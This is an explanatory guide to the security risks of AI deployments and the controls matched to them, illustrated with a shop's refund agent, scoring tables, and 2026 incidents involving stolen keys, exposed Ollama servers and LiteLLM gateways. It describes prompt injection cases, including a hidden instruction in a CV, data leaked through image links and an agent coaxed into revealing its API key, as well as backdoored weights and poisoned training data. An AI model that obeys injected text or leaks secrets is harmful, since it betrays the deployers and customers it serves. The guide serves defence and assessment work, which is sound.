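# Security risk factors in AI deployments and the controls each one requires

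## What security exposure means for an AI deployment

An AI deployment is a model together with the software, data, accounts and people an organisation uses to put it to work. Its security exposure is the set of ways an attacker, or an ordinary mistake, can make it leak information, act wrongly or stop working. That exposure depends on more than the model. An analyst might run a language model on a disconnected laptop to summarise public reports, while a shop uses a copy of the same model to answer customers and issue refunds. Only the shop's copy gives strangers a way in and money to steal. The policy research organisation RAND says in *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* that risk depends on how a system is built and what it connects to, as well as on what its model can do.

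### One request, from browser to log

Suppose a customer of that shop writes that a parcel arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message passes through several parts of the deployment, and at some of them data or instructions cross from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Those crossings deserve the closest look because whoever controls the less trusted side can send something harmful through.

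The customer's browser sends the message to the application, the ordinary program that the shop built around the model. At this point, input from anybody with an internet connection can enter the shop's own software. The application has to establish who is asking and which orders belong to that person. It should do this before the model receives anything, because a model cannot reliably check a claim of identity. No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* diagrams a similar path, with a browser client, an authorisation service, a searchable store and the address where the model accepts requests.

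The application combines the message with the shop's standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to a gateway, a service that passes requests from applications to models and often holds the access keys. The gateway is worth guarding because any program that can reach it may be able to use those keys to spend the shop's money and act with its permissions. If an outside company hosts the model, the prompt, which contains the customer's name and address, also leaves the shop's control at this step.

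The model turns the prompt into output. Its weights crossed the shop's trust boundary long before the customer wrote, when somebody downloaded the file or signed a contract with a provider, and the people who supplied the training data influenced the model even earlier. Suppose the output is a request to look up the returns policy. The application then searches the retrieval store, a collection of documents used to add material to the model's input, and pastes the closest matches into the next prompt. If the store holds supplier manuals, product reviews or old emails, this step also crosses the trust boundary, which is easy to miss. The prompt then contains the shop's instructions alongside text from people who may never have logged in to anything.

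Next the model produces a call to a tool, a function such as one that pays out a refund. The payment system accepts the call because it comes from the shop's own application. Text shaped by a customer, a reviewer and a supplier has now become a command with the shop's authority, and a mistake at this crossing probably does the most damage. Whatever the tool returns, such as a courier's delivery note, goes back into the prompt and brings in more outside text.

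The reply then goes to the customer's browser, where a malicious link in it would appear to come from the shop. The application also writes the prompt, the documents, the tool calls and the reply to a log. Staff with powerful accounts read that log, so they too are exposed to text written by a stranger. The log also collects personal details from databases that only a few employees may open.

RAND says most real-world failures occur in the code that connects such parts, not in the model itself. It gives no count, but the refund example makes the claim plausible because nearly every crossing is in software that the shop wrote or configured.

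### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort the possible harm into several categories. One is confidentiality, which means that only people with permission can read the information. A support assistant breaches confidentiality when its reply to one customer contains another customer's address, and so does a thief who copies a company's private model weights.

Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owners intend. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The recruiter sees a good score, with no leak or crash to reveal the problem, so integrity failures like this one can go unnoticed for a long time.

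Availability means that the system works when its users need it. An attacker can reduce availability by sending requests that make a model compute for as long as possible. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* lists these "energy-latency" attacks among a dozen types. A shop that pays its provider by the word may first notice such an attack when its bill goes up.

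### Why a model is unlike ordinary software

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program runs them. Web developers prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the user's entry separately, so that it never executes the entry. Prompt injection is possible because a model has no such separate channel. David C explains that instructions and data arrive in the same text, and that the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all of it.

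Developers can mark some passages as data, or train a model to give its instructions priority. These measures make attacks harder, but they do not create a boundary that the software enforces. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a trusted program that an attacker tricks into using its own access on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make attacks rarer and less harmful. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the application may be a poor use for a language model.

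A model's behaviour is learned in training rather than written as code. A programmer can open the refund application and find the line that sets the maximum payment. In the model, any equivalent rule is spread across a large set of numbers produced by training, and a reviewer cannot tell from those numbers how the model will respond to a given message. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and its partners warn that because a model learns its decision rules from training data, anyone who can tamper with that data can change how the system decides.

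Security flaws are also often harder to repair in AI systems than in ordinary software. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) examines generative AI systems component by component and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from traditional software flaws. Developers can only partly patch many of these, and a weakness may persist from one model version to the next. The difference is one of degree, though, as Alhajjar and colleagues point out that some architectural weaknesses in conventional computing are just as hard to fix.

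Many deployments also pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a refund the next. Suppose an attack works once in 50 attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of never seeing it work, and may well pass the system. An attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Because one clean run is weak evidence, Alhajjar and colleagues want security tests to include large-scale, randomised trials.

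### Five risk factors

A risk factor is a feature of a deployment that makes an attack or a harmful error more likely or more damaging. The protection a deployment needs depends mostly on five such factors.

- External exposure means that people outside the organisation can reach the deployment over a network. Strangers can then probe it cheaply, and as often as its limits allow.
- Unvetted weights are weights that an organisation runs without having checked where they came from or what they do. Whoever made or altered the file may have put a backdoor in it, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
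- Unknown training data means that the organisation cannot trace what the model learned from. Somebody may have poisoned that data, planting examples so that the trained model misbehaves.
- Personal data may sit in the prompts, the retrieval store, the logs or the training set. A leak then harms people who perhaps never used the system and did not know that it held anything about them.
- Autonomous action means that the system uses its tools without a person approving each step. A wrong output becomes a sent email or a deleted record before anyone has read it.

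External exposure, unvetted weights and unknown training data mainly raise the likelihood of a failure. Personal data and autonomous action mainly raise its damage. The distinction matters because expected loss is probability multiplied by loss. If opening an internal tool to the public lifts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 1% to 10%, and adding customer records lifts the cost of one from €10,000 to €500,000, the expected loss goes from €100 a year to €50,000. (The figures are invented; the multiplication is the point.)

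Personal data and autonomy mainly make a security failure more harmful, but they also make one more likely. Valuable records attract attackers, so holding personal data makes an attempted attack more likely. Autonomy removes the person who might have caught a mistake, so more mistakes get through and each one does more harm.

### Baseline controls, and why they are not enough

A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs a security failure. Baseline controls are those that every deployment needs, whatever its risk factors ("what every system must have", in the words of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*). Most of them come from ordinary IT security. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists, among others, a second proof of identity at login, access rights based on each person's role, encryption, separate network segments for sensitive machines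 and a protected store for access keys. Without these, an attacker can bypass more sophisticated defences. For example, a thief with an administrator's password can copy the whole retrieval store without sending the model a prompt.

Not every item on that baseline list applies to every deployment. For organisations with their own hardware, the list includes guards, biometric entry systems and 90 days of access records. These don't apply to an organisation that rents its model over the internet, because it has no machine room to guard.

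Risk factors add to the baseline because baseline controls mostly control who can use the system. The customer with the broken parcel is allowed to use it, and a login check confirms who the customer is but doesn't limit what the message might make the model do. So an assistant that strangers can reach also needs a limit on how often each of them can send requests, and one that pays refunds on its own needs a cap on refunds or a person's approval above some amount. The analyst's laptop needs neither, and requiring them there would waste time. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches controls to a system in this way, using its owner's answers to questions. The risk that remains once the controls are in place is called the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

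The US standards institute NIST is applying the same logic to its general catalogue of security controls in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order made federal agencies write that in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans separate sets of adjustments for assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and developers. By October 2026 it had posted an outline for predictive models but had not yet released the agent sets.

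*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, is an earlier official statement of the baseline. It is written for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, and expressly not for those that only use a service deployed by others. Much of its advice still applies, including getting a threat model from the developer, inspecting an imported model in an isolated zone before moving it to the main network, and keeping a quick way to return to the last good version.

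The guidance predates the wide use of agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, and does not mention them. It mentions prompt injection once, as an example of malicious input that validation and sanitisation should reduce. Twenty months later, David C cautioned against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack indefinitely. Six of the seven agencies have since covered agents separately in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which still lists the 2024 document as further reading.

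### Two meanings of "high-risk"

In security work, "high-risk" describes a deployment's exposure and the consequences of its failure. RAND's *Considerations for High-Risk AI Systems* bases the term on how people use the model and what the model can do. A deployment is high-risk in this sense when its risk factors make failure so likely, or so damaging, that baseline controls are not enough.

In the European Union's AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that depends on what a system is used for. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product must pass an outside conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is among the uses listed in the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. "Intended purpose" means the use that the provider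 describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, according to the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). After a postponement in 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

A system can be legally high-risk but have modest security exposure, and the reverse is also possible. An example of the first is a credit-scoring model on a bank's closed network, where a loan officer decides every case. Outsiders cannot reach the model and it cannot act alone, so its exposure is modest apart from the personal data it holds. It is still legally high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the draft guidelines, reports that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and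 so does not affect its category. A security assessor, however, would count the loan officer as a control that limits the damage.

An agent that edits the shop's website might also hold the password to its customer database. Website maintenance is not one of the listed purposes, but an attacker who gained control of that agent could copy every customer's record. The legal category can also change without any change to the software. If the shop starts using its support assistant to screen job applicants, it has changed the assistant's intended purpose and may take on a provider's duties under the Act.

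## How to find which risk factors a deployment has

An assessor first lists the parts of the deployment and draws how data moves between them, because nobody can reliably say whether a system holds personal data, for example, without knowing every place it keeps data. The assessor then answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about risk and records the evidence for each answer. An answer of "unknown" counts as "yes" until somebody shows that the answer is "no".

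### The inventory and the drawing

The inventory covers every model, data source, account, tool and outside supplier. For the shop's refund assistant, the models include the language model and often a smaller one that helps the retrieval store find the closest documents. People forget the smaller model because it never writes anything. The data sources are the standing instructions, the returns policy, the product reviews, the courier's notes, the order database and the log. The accounts include the one that pays refunds, the gateway's access key and the staff logins that open the log. The tools look up orders and pay refunds. The suppliers are the company that hosts the model, the courier and the payment firm.

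OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, has a longer list in the *General controls* section of its AI Exchange, an online guide to securing AI. This list adds test data and the records of how a model was developed. OWASP suggests that an organisation starting from nothing survey its staff about their current AI use, ideas for new uses and any concerns.

Each entry also needs the name of whoever is responsible for it. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* distinguishes between renting a hosted model, running a model that somebody else made, and training or adapting one. A customer who rents still has to secure the application, the prompts, the retrieved documents and the tool permissions. Because one product often mixes these arrangements, OWASP recommends recording responsibility for each component. The shop might rent its language model but run the small search model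 on its own server. If the shop recorded only "hosted", nobody would check the search model's file.

The assessor next draws a diagram of the deployment, with an arrow for every movement of data, and marks the arrows that start with a less trusted party. According to No Starch Press, the usual order is to identify boundaries, then valuable assets, then data flows, and then threats. The diagram is also an easy way to check the inventory. A data source with no arrow is either unused or has a flow that the assessor missed, and an arrow to something not in the inventory means the inventory is incomplete.

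### The questions

Three questions for each risk factor are enough for a first assessment. "Yes" always means more risk.

External exposure:

- Can people outside the organisation send input to the system over a network?
- Can any of them do so without proving who they are?
- Does the model read text that outsiders wrote, such as web pages, emails, reviews or uploaded files?

Unvetted weights:

- Does the deployment include a model file that nobody has matched to a named developer's release?
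- Has an outside party altered the weights since that release, for example by training them further?
- Can a new version of the model go into service before the organisation has tested it?

Unknown training data:

- Did any model learn from data whose sources the organisation cannot list?
- Has anyone adapted a model to this task with data that the organisation has not inspected?
- Does a model keep learning from what users type or from the documents it handles?

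Personal data:

- Do the prompts, retrieval store, logs or training data contain information about identifiable people?
- Could a leak of that information do someone serious harm, such as theft, dismissal or the exposure of an illness?
- Can the system retrieve records that the person using it has no right to see?

Autonomous action:

- Can the model's output change anything outside the conversation before a person has approved the change?
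- Is any such change hard to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent email?
- Does the system's account have access that its task does not need?

The question about outside text belongs under external exposure because someone who writes a web page can get instructions to a model without connecting to the system.

The assessor records the evidence beside each answer, along with who checked it and when. Good evidence that no outsider can reach the system would be a copy of the firewall rules and the result of an attempt to connect from outside. A developer's recollection is weak evidence. SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool*, a questionnaire from a security training organisation, applies a similar rule. Users who can describe a capability but cannot document it may rate themselves no higher than stage 2 of 5.

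"Unknown" has to count as "yes" because otherwise the deployment with the worst records would look the safest. Unknowns are also common. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US nonprofit MITRE, says that most organisations acquire large language models with "little or no method" of determining the risks of running them. But vendors of commercial language models say little about their training data, so under this rule almost every deployment built on one gets a "yes" for unlisted sources, and that answer does little to tell deployments apart.

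Writing "unknown" next to the "yes" is useful because a confirmed "yes" needs a control, while an unknown may need only a call to the supplier. If the supplier will not explain how it handles a risk, OWASP says the customer can accept the risk, add its own protections, or not use that supplier.

### Three deployments scored

One point for each "yes" gives every factor a score from 0 to 3. The three deployments below are invented.

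| Risk factor | Internal summariser | Public question-answering bot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| External exposure | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Unvetted weights | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown training data | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal data | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Autonomous action | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 10 |

A personnel department uses a language model to summarise notes on staff grievances. The model runs on the company's own server, where a developer installed it after downloading it. Someone the company doesn't know had fine-tuned a well-known model to write summaries, using data that nobody at the company has seen. The notes name employees, and someone could lose their job if they leaked. But outsiders can't reach the system, and it only writes text for a person to read.

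The bot answers product questions on a public website that requires no login, and it searches customer reviews to answer them. A known provider hosts the model and may update it without warning. Visitors sometimes type their names, which end up in the log.

The refund agent uses the same hosted model. Its customers have to log in, which lowers its exposure score by one point, but it also reads reviews and couriers' notes. It holds addresses and payment details, and its account can open every customer's orders. It pays refunds without approval, and it can also edit delivery addresses, which refunds do not require.

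The summariser and the bot both score 6 but need almost entirely different controls. A manager who saw only the totals might buy the same protection for both. The personnel department should replace the summariser's downloaded model file with the original developer's version, or have someone test it for hidden behaviour, before the summariser processes another grievance. It should also restrict who can read the summaries. Limiting requests would achieve little, because only a few employees use the summariser. The bot needs a request limit, a spending cap and some control over the links in its replies. Its owner cannot check the model file, because they never hold it.

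The totals also depend on the weight given to each factor. An assessor might reasonably count personal data and autonomous action double, since they mainly increase the damage. The summariser would then score 8, the bot 7 and the agent 16. The agent scores highest either way, so the total is a fair guide to which deployment to examine first. However, it is a poor basis for choosing controls, and it doesn't account for how factors can make each other worse.

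### How RAND ranks controls

RAND's guide and tool (Hodgson et al., 12 February 2026) turn a user's answers about a system into a list of suggested controls. The guide sorts controls into 15 families and shows where each applies across four lifecycle stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. Eleven families, including access control and supply chain security, appear at all four stages because the same safeguard takes a different form at each one.

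Every control has an identifier. HT.ACA-1, from the "human talent" part of the design stage, is RAND's rule that people get access to sensitive data only as needed. In RAND's *Operate*, the list for models that an organisation uses internally includes II.SML-1, regular monitoring and auditing of exchanges with the model, and II.NSS-2, which limits the network resources and internal services a language model can reach.

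RAND ranked the controls by a weighted sum, using lists of threats from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. A control's score is the total weight of the threats it addresses. RAND lists 19 threats for monitoring (II.SML-1) and four for restricting the model's access (II.NSS-2), so monitoring would score almost five times as high if all threats had equal weight.

For the refund agent, that order is probably wrong. Monitoring might reveal a fraudulent refund in time to stop the next one, but restricting what the agent can reach would keep a manipulated agent out of the company's other systems. A sum of threats counts how many threats a control addresses, so a control that rarely stops an attack gets the same credit as one that nearly always does. The sum also leaves out what the control costs, whether the organisation already has it and whether the threat applies to this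 deployment.

Overlapping threats can distort the sum further. RAND lists four threats for II.OSCM-2, a central inventory of the models in use, including both "Model Theft" and "Model Stealing Attack". Lower weights could correct for this double counting. But a threat has the same weight for every control, so the weights can't reflect how well a particular control works against it.

RAND acknowledges much of this, warning that an organisation's risk profile may differ depending on its threats and existing controls, and offering the ranking as "a starting point for consideration". Hodgson and colleagues add that the guide is not meant to replace compliance frameworks, legal advice or expert consultation. OWASP covers some of what the sum leaves out by advising organisations to weigh a control's cost against its effectiveness and the level of risk, then start with the worst threats and the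 cheapest useful controls.

### Starting from threats or from controls

The decision tree in OWASP's AI Exchange starts from a catalogue of threats and uses questions to discard those that do not apply. The questions cover whether the model is generative, who trains it and who runs it, whether the system adds documents or standing instructions to the model's input, whether the output can trigger actions, and whether the input or training data is sensitive. For example, if a supplier trains the model, the assessor considers whether somebody tampered with it before delivery. If the organisation trains it, the assessor considers poisoned data and attackers who might alter the model during development. Every system needs protection against overuse that exhausts its capacity or budget.

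An assessor can rule out a threat that applies in theory if it could do no harm in the deployment being assessed. OWASP gives the example of an agent open to indirect prompt injection whose owner worries only about leaks of company data. If the system has no way to send data to an attacker, the owner can leave that risk untreated. This saves work, but it depends on an accurate map of the data flows. OWASP also points out that a manipulated model can write a link to an image on an attacker's server and put secret data in the link's address, so an assessor who checked only for an email tool would wrongly dismiss the threat.

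SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues, starts from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, which US federal agencies already use, and picks out 100 that AI may affect. It divides a system into its environment, AI platform (the software), models and data. For each threat, it lists the relevant controls for each part and describes the residual risk. For "excessive agency", meaning that an AI component has more access or freedom than its task needs, it lists controls including AC-06 (least privilege) and CM-07 (least functionality, which means turning off whatever the system does not need). It adds that it may still be difficult to foresee every way such freedom could cause trouble. An appendix gives assessors interview questions and the answers to expect.

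A federal agency can adopt SAFE-AI without changing its assessment process much, and the expected answers make evidence easier to check. A small shop would probably do better with OWASP's tree, which removes irrelevant threats before anyone has to read about controls. SAFE-AI predates NIST's own AI overlays for the catalogue. Its list of 100 controls omits CM-08, the control for keeping an inventory of system components. Agencies should already have CM-08 in their ordinary baseline, but anyone who worked from the 100 alone would miss the inventory, which the rest of the assessment depends on.

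### How inventories fail

Some AI tools never get into the inventory because staff adopted them without approval, which the consultancy Booz Allen calls "shadow AI". For example, if a shop employee pastes customers' complaints into a free chatbot to draft replies, personal data goes to a company that has no contract with the shop, and nobody has asked any of the 15 questions about the chatbot. A staff survey will find some of this use, but people who expect trouble may not answer honestly. Expense claims and network records of visits to AI services provide an independent check. SAFE-AI's list includes a control on software that users install, CM-11, but a chatbot in a browser needs no installation.

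The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report (2025)* cites Cisco's own research, in which only 33% of companies had a formal change management plan to guide employees through AI adoption. This is only indirect evidence that few companies keep an accurate inventory, because a plan for guiding employees is not an inventory and Cisco sells security products.

Suppliers can also add AI to a product the organisation already uses, and Booz Allen warns that some do so without notifying users. The shop's help-desk software, for example, might gain a feature that summarises complaints using another company's model. A review that covers only new purchases will miss this change. A contract can require the supplier to give notice and to leave new AI features off until the customer turns them on. Without such a clause, somebody has to read the release notes and check the settings after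 each update.

Even a complete inventory goes out of date when access grows after approval. Suppose the shop approved the refund agent when it could only open the asking customer's orders and pay refunds. It would have scored 8 in total, including 2 for personal data and 2 for autonomous action. Later, a developer fixed a slow search by giving the agent's account access to the whole order table. A manager then let the agent edit addresses for a holiday campaign, and nobody withdrew the permission in January. Each change had a sensible reason, but together they raised the score to 10 without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

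Under RAND's II.OSCM-1, organisations document and review all changes to training data, model code and configurations. Account permissions should be part of the same review. The assessor can compare what each account may do now with what the approver agreed to, both on a fixed date and whenever someone adds a tool or data source. Any permission outside the approval should be removed unless someone can show that the task needs it and the approver accepts the higher score.

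## Services that strangers can reach over a network

The most direct kind of external exposure is a model server, gateway or application that accepts requests from outside the organisation. (Outsiders can also reach a model through the web pages and emails it reads, but that requires different controls.) The exposure may be deliberate, as when a shop offers the public a question-answering bot, or accidental. For example, Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware, by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. A developer who wants to use it from a second computer changes one setting. If the machine has a public address and no firewall in front of it, anyone on the internet can then use it.

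### What an outsider can gain

The simplest gain for an attacker is free computing. Anyone who can send requests to an open server, or who holds a stolen access key, can use a large model at the owner's expense. Some thieves resell this access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traced one reseller, silver.inc, which offered models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price. Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a market of such resellers, known as "transfer stations". Their operators pool stolen keys, switch between them and bill the customers, many of whom are developers looking for lower prices.

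Intruders can also use a hijacked server to attack other people. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an intruder who used a decoy server to run an automated hacking agent against a French online shop. The intruder told the agent to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission.

Access keys are more useful to a thief than time on one server because they work from anywhere, even after the owner fixes the flaw that exposed them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a key stolen. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, a researcher put an application online behind a login, but a flaw silently disabled the login. An intruder then asked the agent inside the application for its provider's key and got it.

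Other users' conversations may leak as well. NewMaxx (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama that let anyone read parts of the server's memory in three requests, without logging in. That memory could include other people's conversations. Ollama's developers released a fix in February 2026 but did not label it as a security update, so many operators had no reason to install it quickly before researchers disclosed the flaw in May.

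Attackers can also use an exposed service to reach the internal network, especially if the service uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. An MCP server may be able to open files, query databases or run commands. By late January 2026, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic that Cohen and Fogel recorded.

In an attack called model extraction, the attacker sends a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the questions and answers until it responds much as the original does. This doesn't require access to the original's weights. The attack matters most to an organisation that has paid to adapt a model to its own work. The shop has less to lose, since most of what anyone could copy from its bot belongs to the provider. Unit 42 warns that states could use transfer stations to train their own models on the answers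 of better ones, though it describes no specific case.

Finally, a stranger can cause an outage by using up capacity. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026), a summary of research by Google and its Mandiant unit, describes a thief who used up a company's account quotas to serve a reseller's customers. Once a quota is gone, the provider refuses the company's own requests too.

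### How quickly strangers find these services

The largest count comes from *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLABS published in early 2026 with Censys, an internet-scanning company. Over 293 days, the two teams found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries. That total is cumulative, so fewer were open on any one day, and 36% of the servers were seen only once. About 23,000 servers accounted for roughly three quarters of the sightings, and that group is probably the better measure of persistent exposure.

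Over 48% of the servers advertised tool calling. This shows that a model can produce tool calls, but not that it is connected to anyone's files or email. A scan also cannot show whether anyone has abused a server, and SentinelLABS often couldn't identify a server's owner.

Researchers record attacks with honeypots, which are decoy servers. Pillar Security, where Cohen and Fogel work, used them to capture 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Test requests from silver.inc followed public scans by two to eight hours on average, so a reseller may try a server the same day its owner exposes it by mistake. Cohen and Fogel do not give the number of decoys, so readers cannot work out how many attacks one server should expect.

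The number of attack sessions doesn't reliably indicate the number of attackers. eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions* reports that two IP addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions recorded by the monitoring firm GreyNoise.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* is useful for its account of what intruders do once they are inside, but it contains no session counts. On decoys running LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, intruders read the master key from the running program's memory because no file on the disk contained it. They also asked which company's model was behind the gateway, presumably to judge what the access was worth. In another group of attacks, intruders tricked agents into running commands. Wiz recorded the commands but not the prompts, and the sample prompt it prints is a reconstruction.

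Decoys record attempts and methods but not losses, because they have no real customers or bills. Incident responders see losses, but only when a victim calls them. Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves fed stolen credentials into a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. It does not say how many. A company that loses $300 is unlikely to hire an incident response team, so the typical theft is probably much smaller than in these cases.

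Each of these security firms sells protection against what it describes, but they used different methods and agree that strangers find open AI services quickly and look for keys. None of them gives the yearly chance of a theft from a particular open server, which an assessor would need to calculate an expected loss.

### LiteLLM and the keys inside a gateway

A single LiteLLM gateway may hold a key for every model provider a company uses, the password to the gateway's database, and a master key that can issue more keys. In 2026, attackers targeted these secrets in several ways.

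On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when building releases. The malicious code searched each machine for passwords and keys and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

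PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the files. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Nobody has explained the discrepancy. Both download counts probably overstate the number of victims, since an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image fixes the version of each component.

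A flaw in the gateway's own code, CVE-2026-42208, was disclosed in April. When LiteLLM checked a caller's key, it inserted the key directly into a database command, so a stranger could carry out an SQL injection without logging in. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) records the first attempt 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's global advisory database, a little over five days after LiteLLM's own notice. The attacker immediately targeted the three tables that hold keys and settings. Clark saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards, so this is good evidence of what attackers want but not of a successful theft.

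In March, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier to avoid a poisoned package, and then released 1.83.0 as a clean replacement. Both releases contained the April injection flaw, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. An organisation that installed either one and then stopped reading the notices was still exposed to that flaw.

Microsoft (2026) later investigated a break-in at a real LiteLLM gateway. The attackers probably got in through another flaw, CVE-2026-42271. They ran commands on the gateway, took the database password from its settings and used it to collect provider keys from the database. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Microsoft now advises companies to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", which ranks them among a company's most sensitive systems.

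### Controls, from the outside in

The simplest control is to give a service no public address. The personnel department's summariser doesn't need one, and neither does the shop's gateway, because only the shop's own application has to reach it. Removing the address stops scanners and resellers from connecting. It doesn't protect against an infected laptop inside the network or a stolen provider key, which can be used at the provider's public address.

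Any service that must stay reachable needs authentication. Cohen and Fogel expect this to eliminate opportunistic attacks by operations like silver.inc. But authentication fails when the check is faulty. Wiz found attackers exploiting a LiteLLM flaw that let in anyone who offered a one-letter key. It also found attackers trying the default master key, which some owners never change. After every update, the owner should therefore test the login from outside, with no key and with a wrong one. Such a test would have revealed METR's failure.

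RAND recommends giving each application its own key, restricted to what that application needs. If the bot's key leaks, the shop can cancel it without stopping refunds. Keys should also expire soon to limit how long a thief can use them, though an hour is plenty for someone who starts reselling within minutes. Separate keys don't help if the attacker controls the machine that stores them. In another break-in that Microsoft examined, the intruder altered a retrieval platform called RAGFlow so that it forwarded every newly entered key. A victim who changed the keys before cleaning the machine would have sent the new ones to the intruder.

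Request limits restrict how fast each caller can send requests, and spending limits restrict the total spent. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, by Shivam, describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which a thief made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the limits slowed the traffic. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that another thief got around such limits by constantly creating and deleting accounts. Organisations should limit their total usage as well as each account's, and allow few people to create accounts.

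Request limits also slow model extraction. If a useful copy takes 100,000 answers and each account is limited to 500 questions a day, an attacker needs 200 days with one account but only one day with 200 fake accounts. The limit therefore provides little protection unless the provider makes accounts hard to open or looks for groups of accounts that send similar questions.

Network segmentation means putting the gateway, its database and the shop's other systems in separate zones with few permitted connections between them. An intruder who gets into one zone has trouble reaching the others, but still gets whatever is stored in that zone. After its incidents, METR moved its public applications into an environment cut off from its internal systems.

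Outbound filtering blocks connections from the gateway to any address except those it needs, such as the model providers'. It would have stopped the March malware from sending stolen data to the fake LiteLLM address, at least on machines behind the filter. It also blocks attempts to make a gateway send its keys to an attacker's server, of which Zenity recorded almost 3,000. It does not stop the April injection, because the attacker receives the stolen data in the reply to their own request.

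Patching needs a deadline measured in days. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the US government's record of the April flaw, shows that officials added the flaw to the list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May and gave federal agencies until 11 May to fix it. That deadline was quick by government standards, but it fell 15 days after the first attack Clark saw. In June CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer lower-risk ones. An owner who can't patch a public gateway within a day or two should take it offline until it is patched.

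Installing every new release immediately is also risky, as the March attack showed. PyPI suggests refusing releases less than three days old, with an exception for security fixes. That delay would have kept out both poisoned versions. Patching does not invalidate stolen keys, so Clark advises replacing every key on any vulnerable gateway that was reachable from the internet.

Logs can shorten the time it takes to detect an attack, though they don't prevent one by themselves. Wiz recommends an alert whenever an AI server starts a command shell, which is rarely needed in normal operation. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* suggests watching for logins from places where the company has no staff, and sending billing alerts to the security team as well as to finance. Monitoring only the volume of usage can miss theft. METR's evaluations use so many tokens that a three-week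 theft did not stand out, and some thieves test stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alarm.

### What one stolen key costs

Suppose a thief takes the shop's provider key just after midnight on a Saturday and uses 2 million tokens a minute, at an average price of $10 per million. The loss is tokens per minute × price per token × 60 × hours to detection, which comes to $20 a minute, or $1,200 an hour. A spending cap of $500 a day would cut the thief off after 25 minutes, until the cap resets at the next midnight.

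| Time to detection | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $500 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1,200 | $500 |
| 8 hours | $9,600 | $500 |
| 60 hours (Monday noon) | $72,000 | $1,500 |
| 3 weeks | $604,800 | $10,500 |

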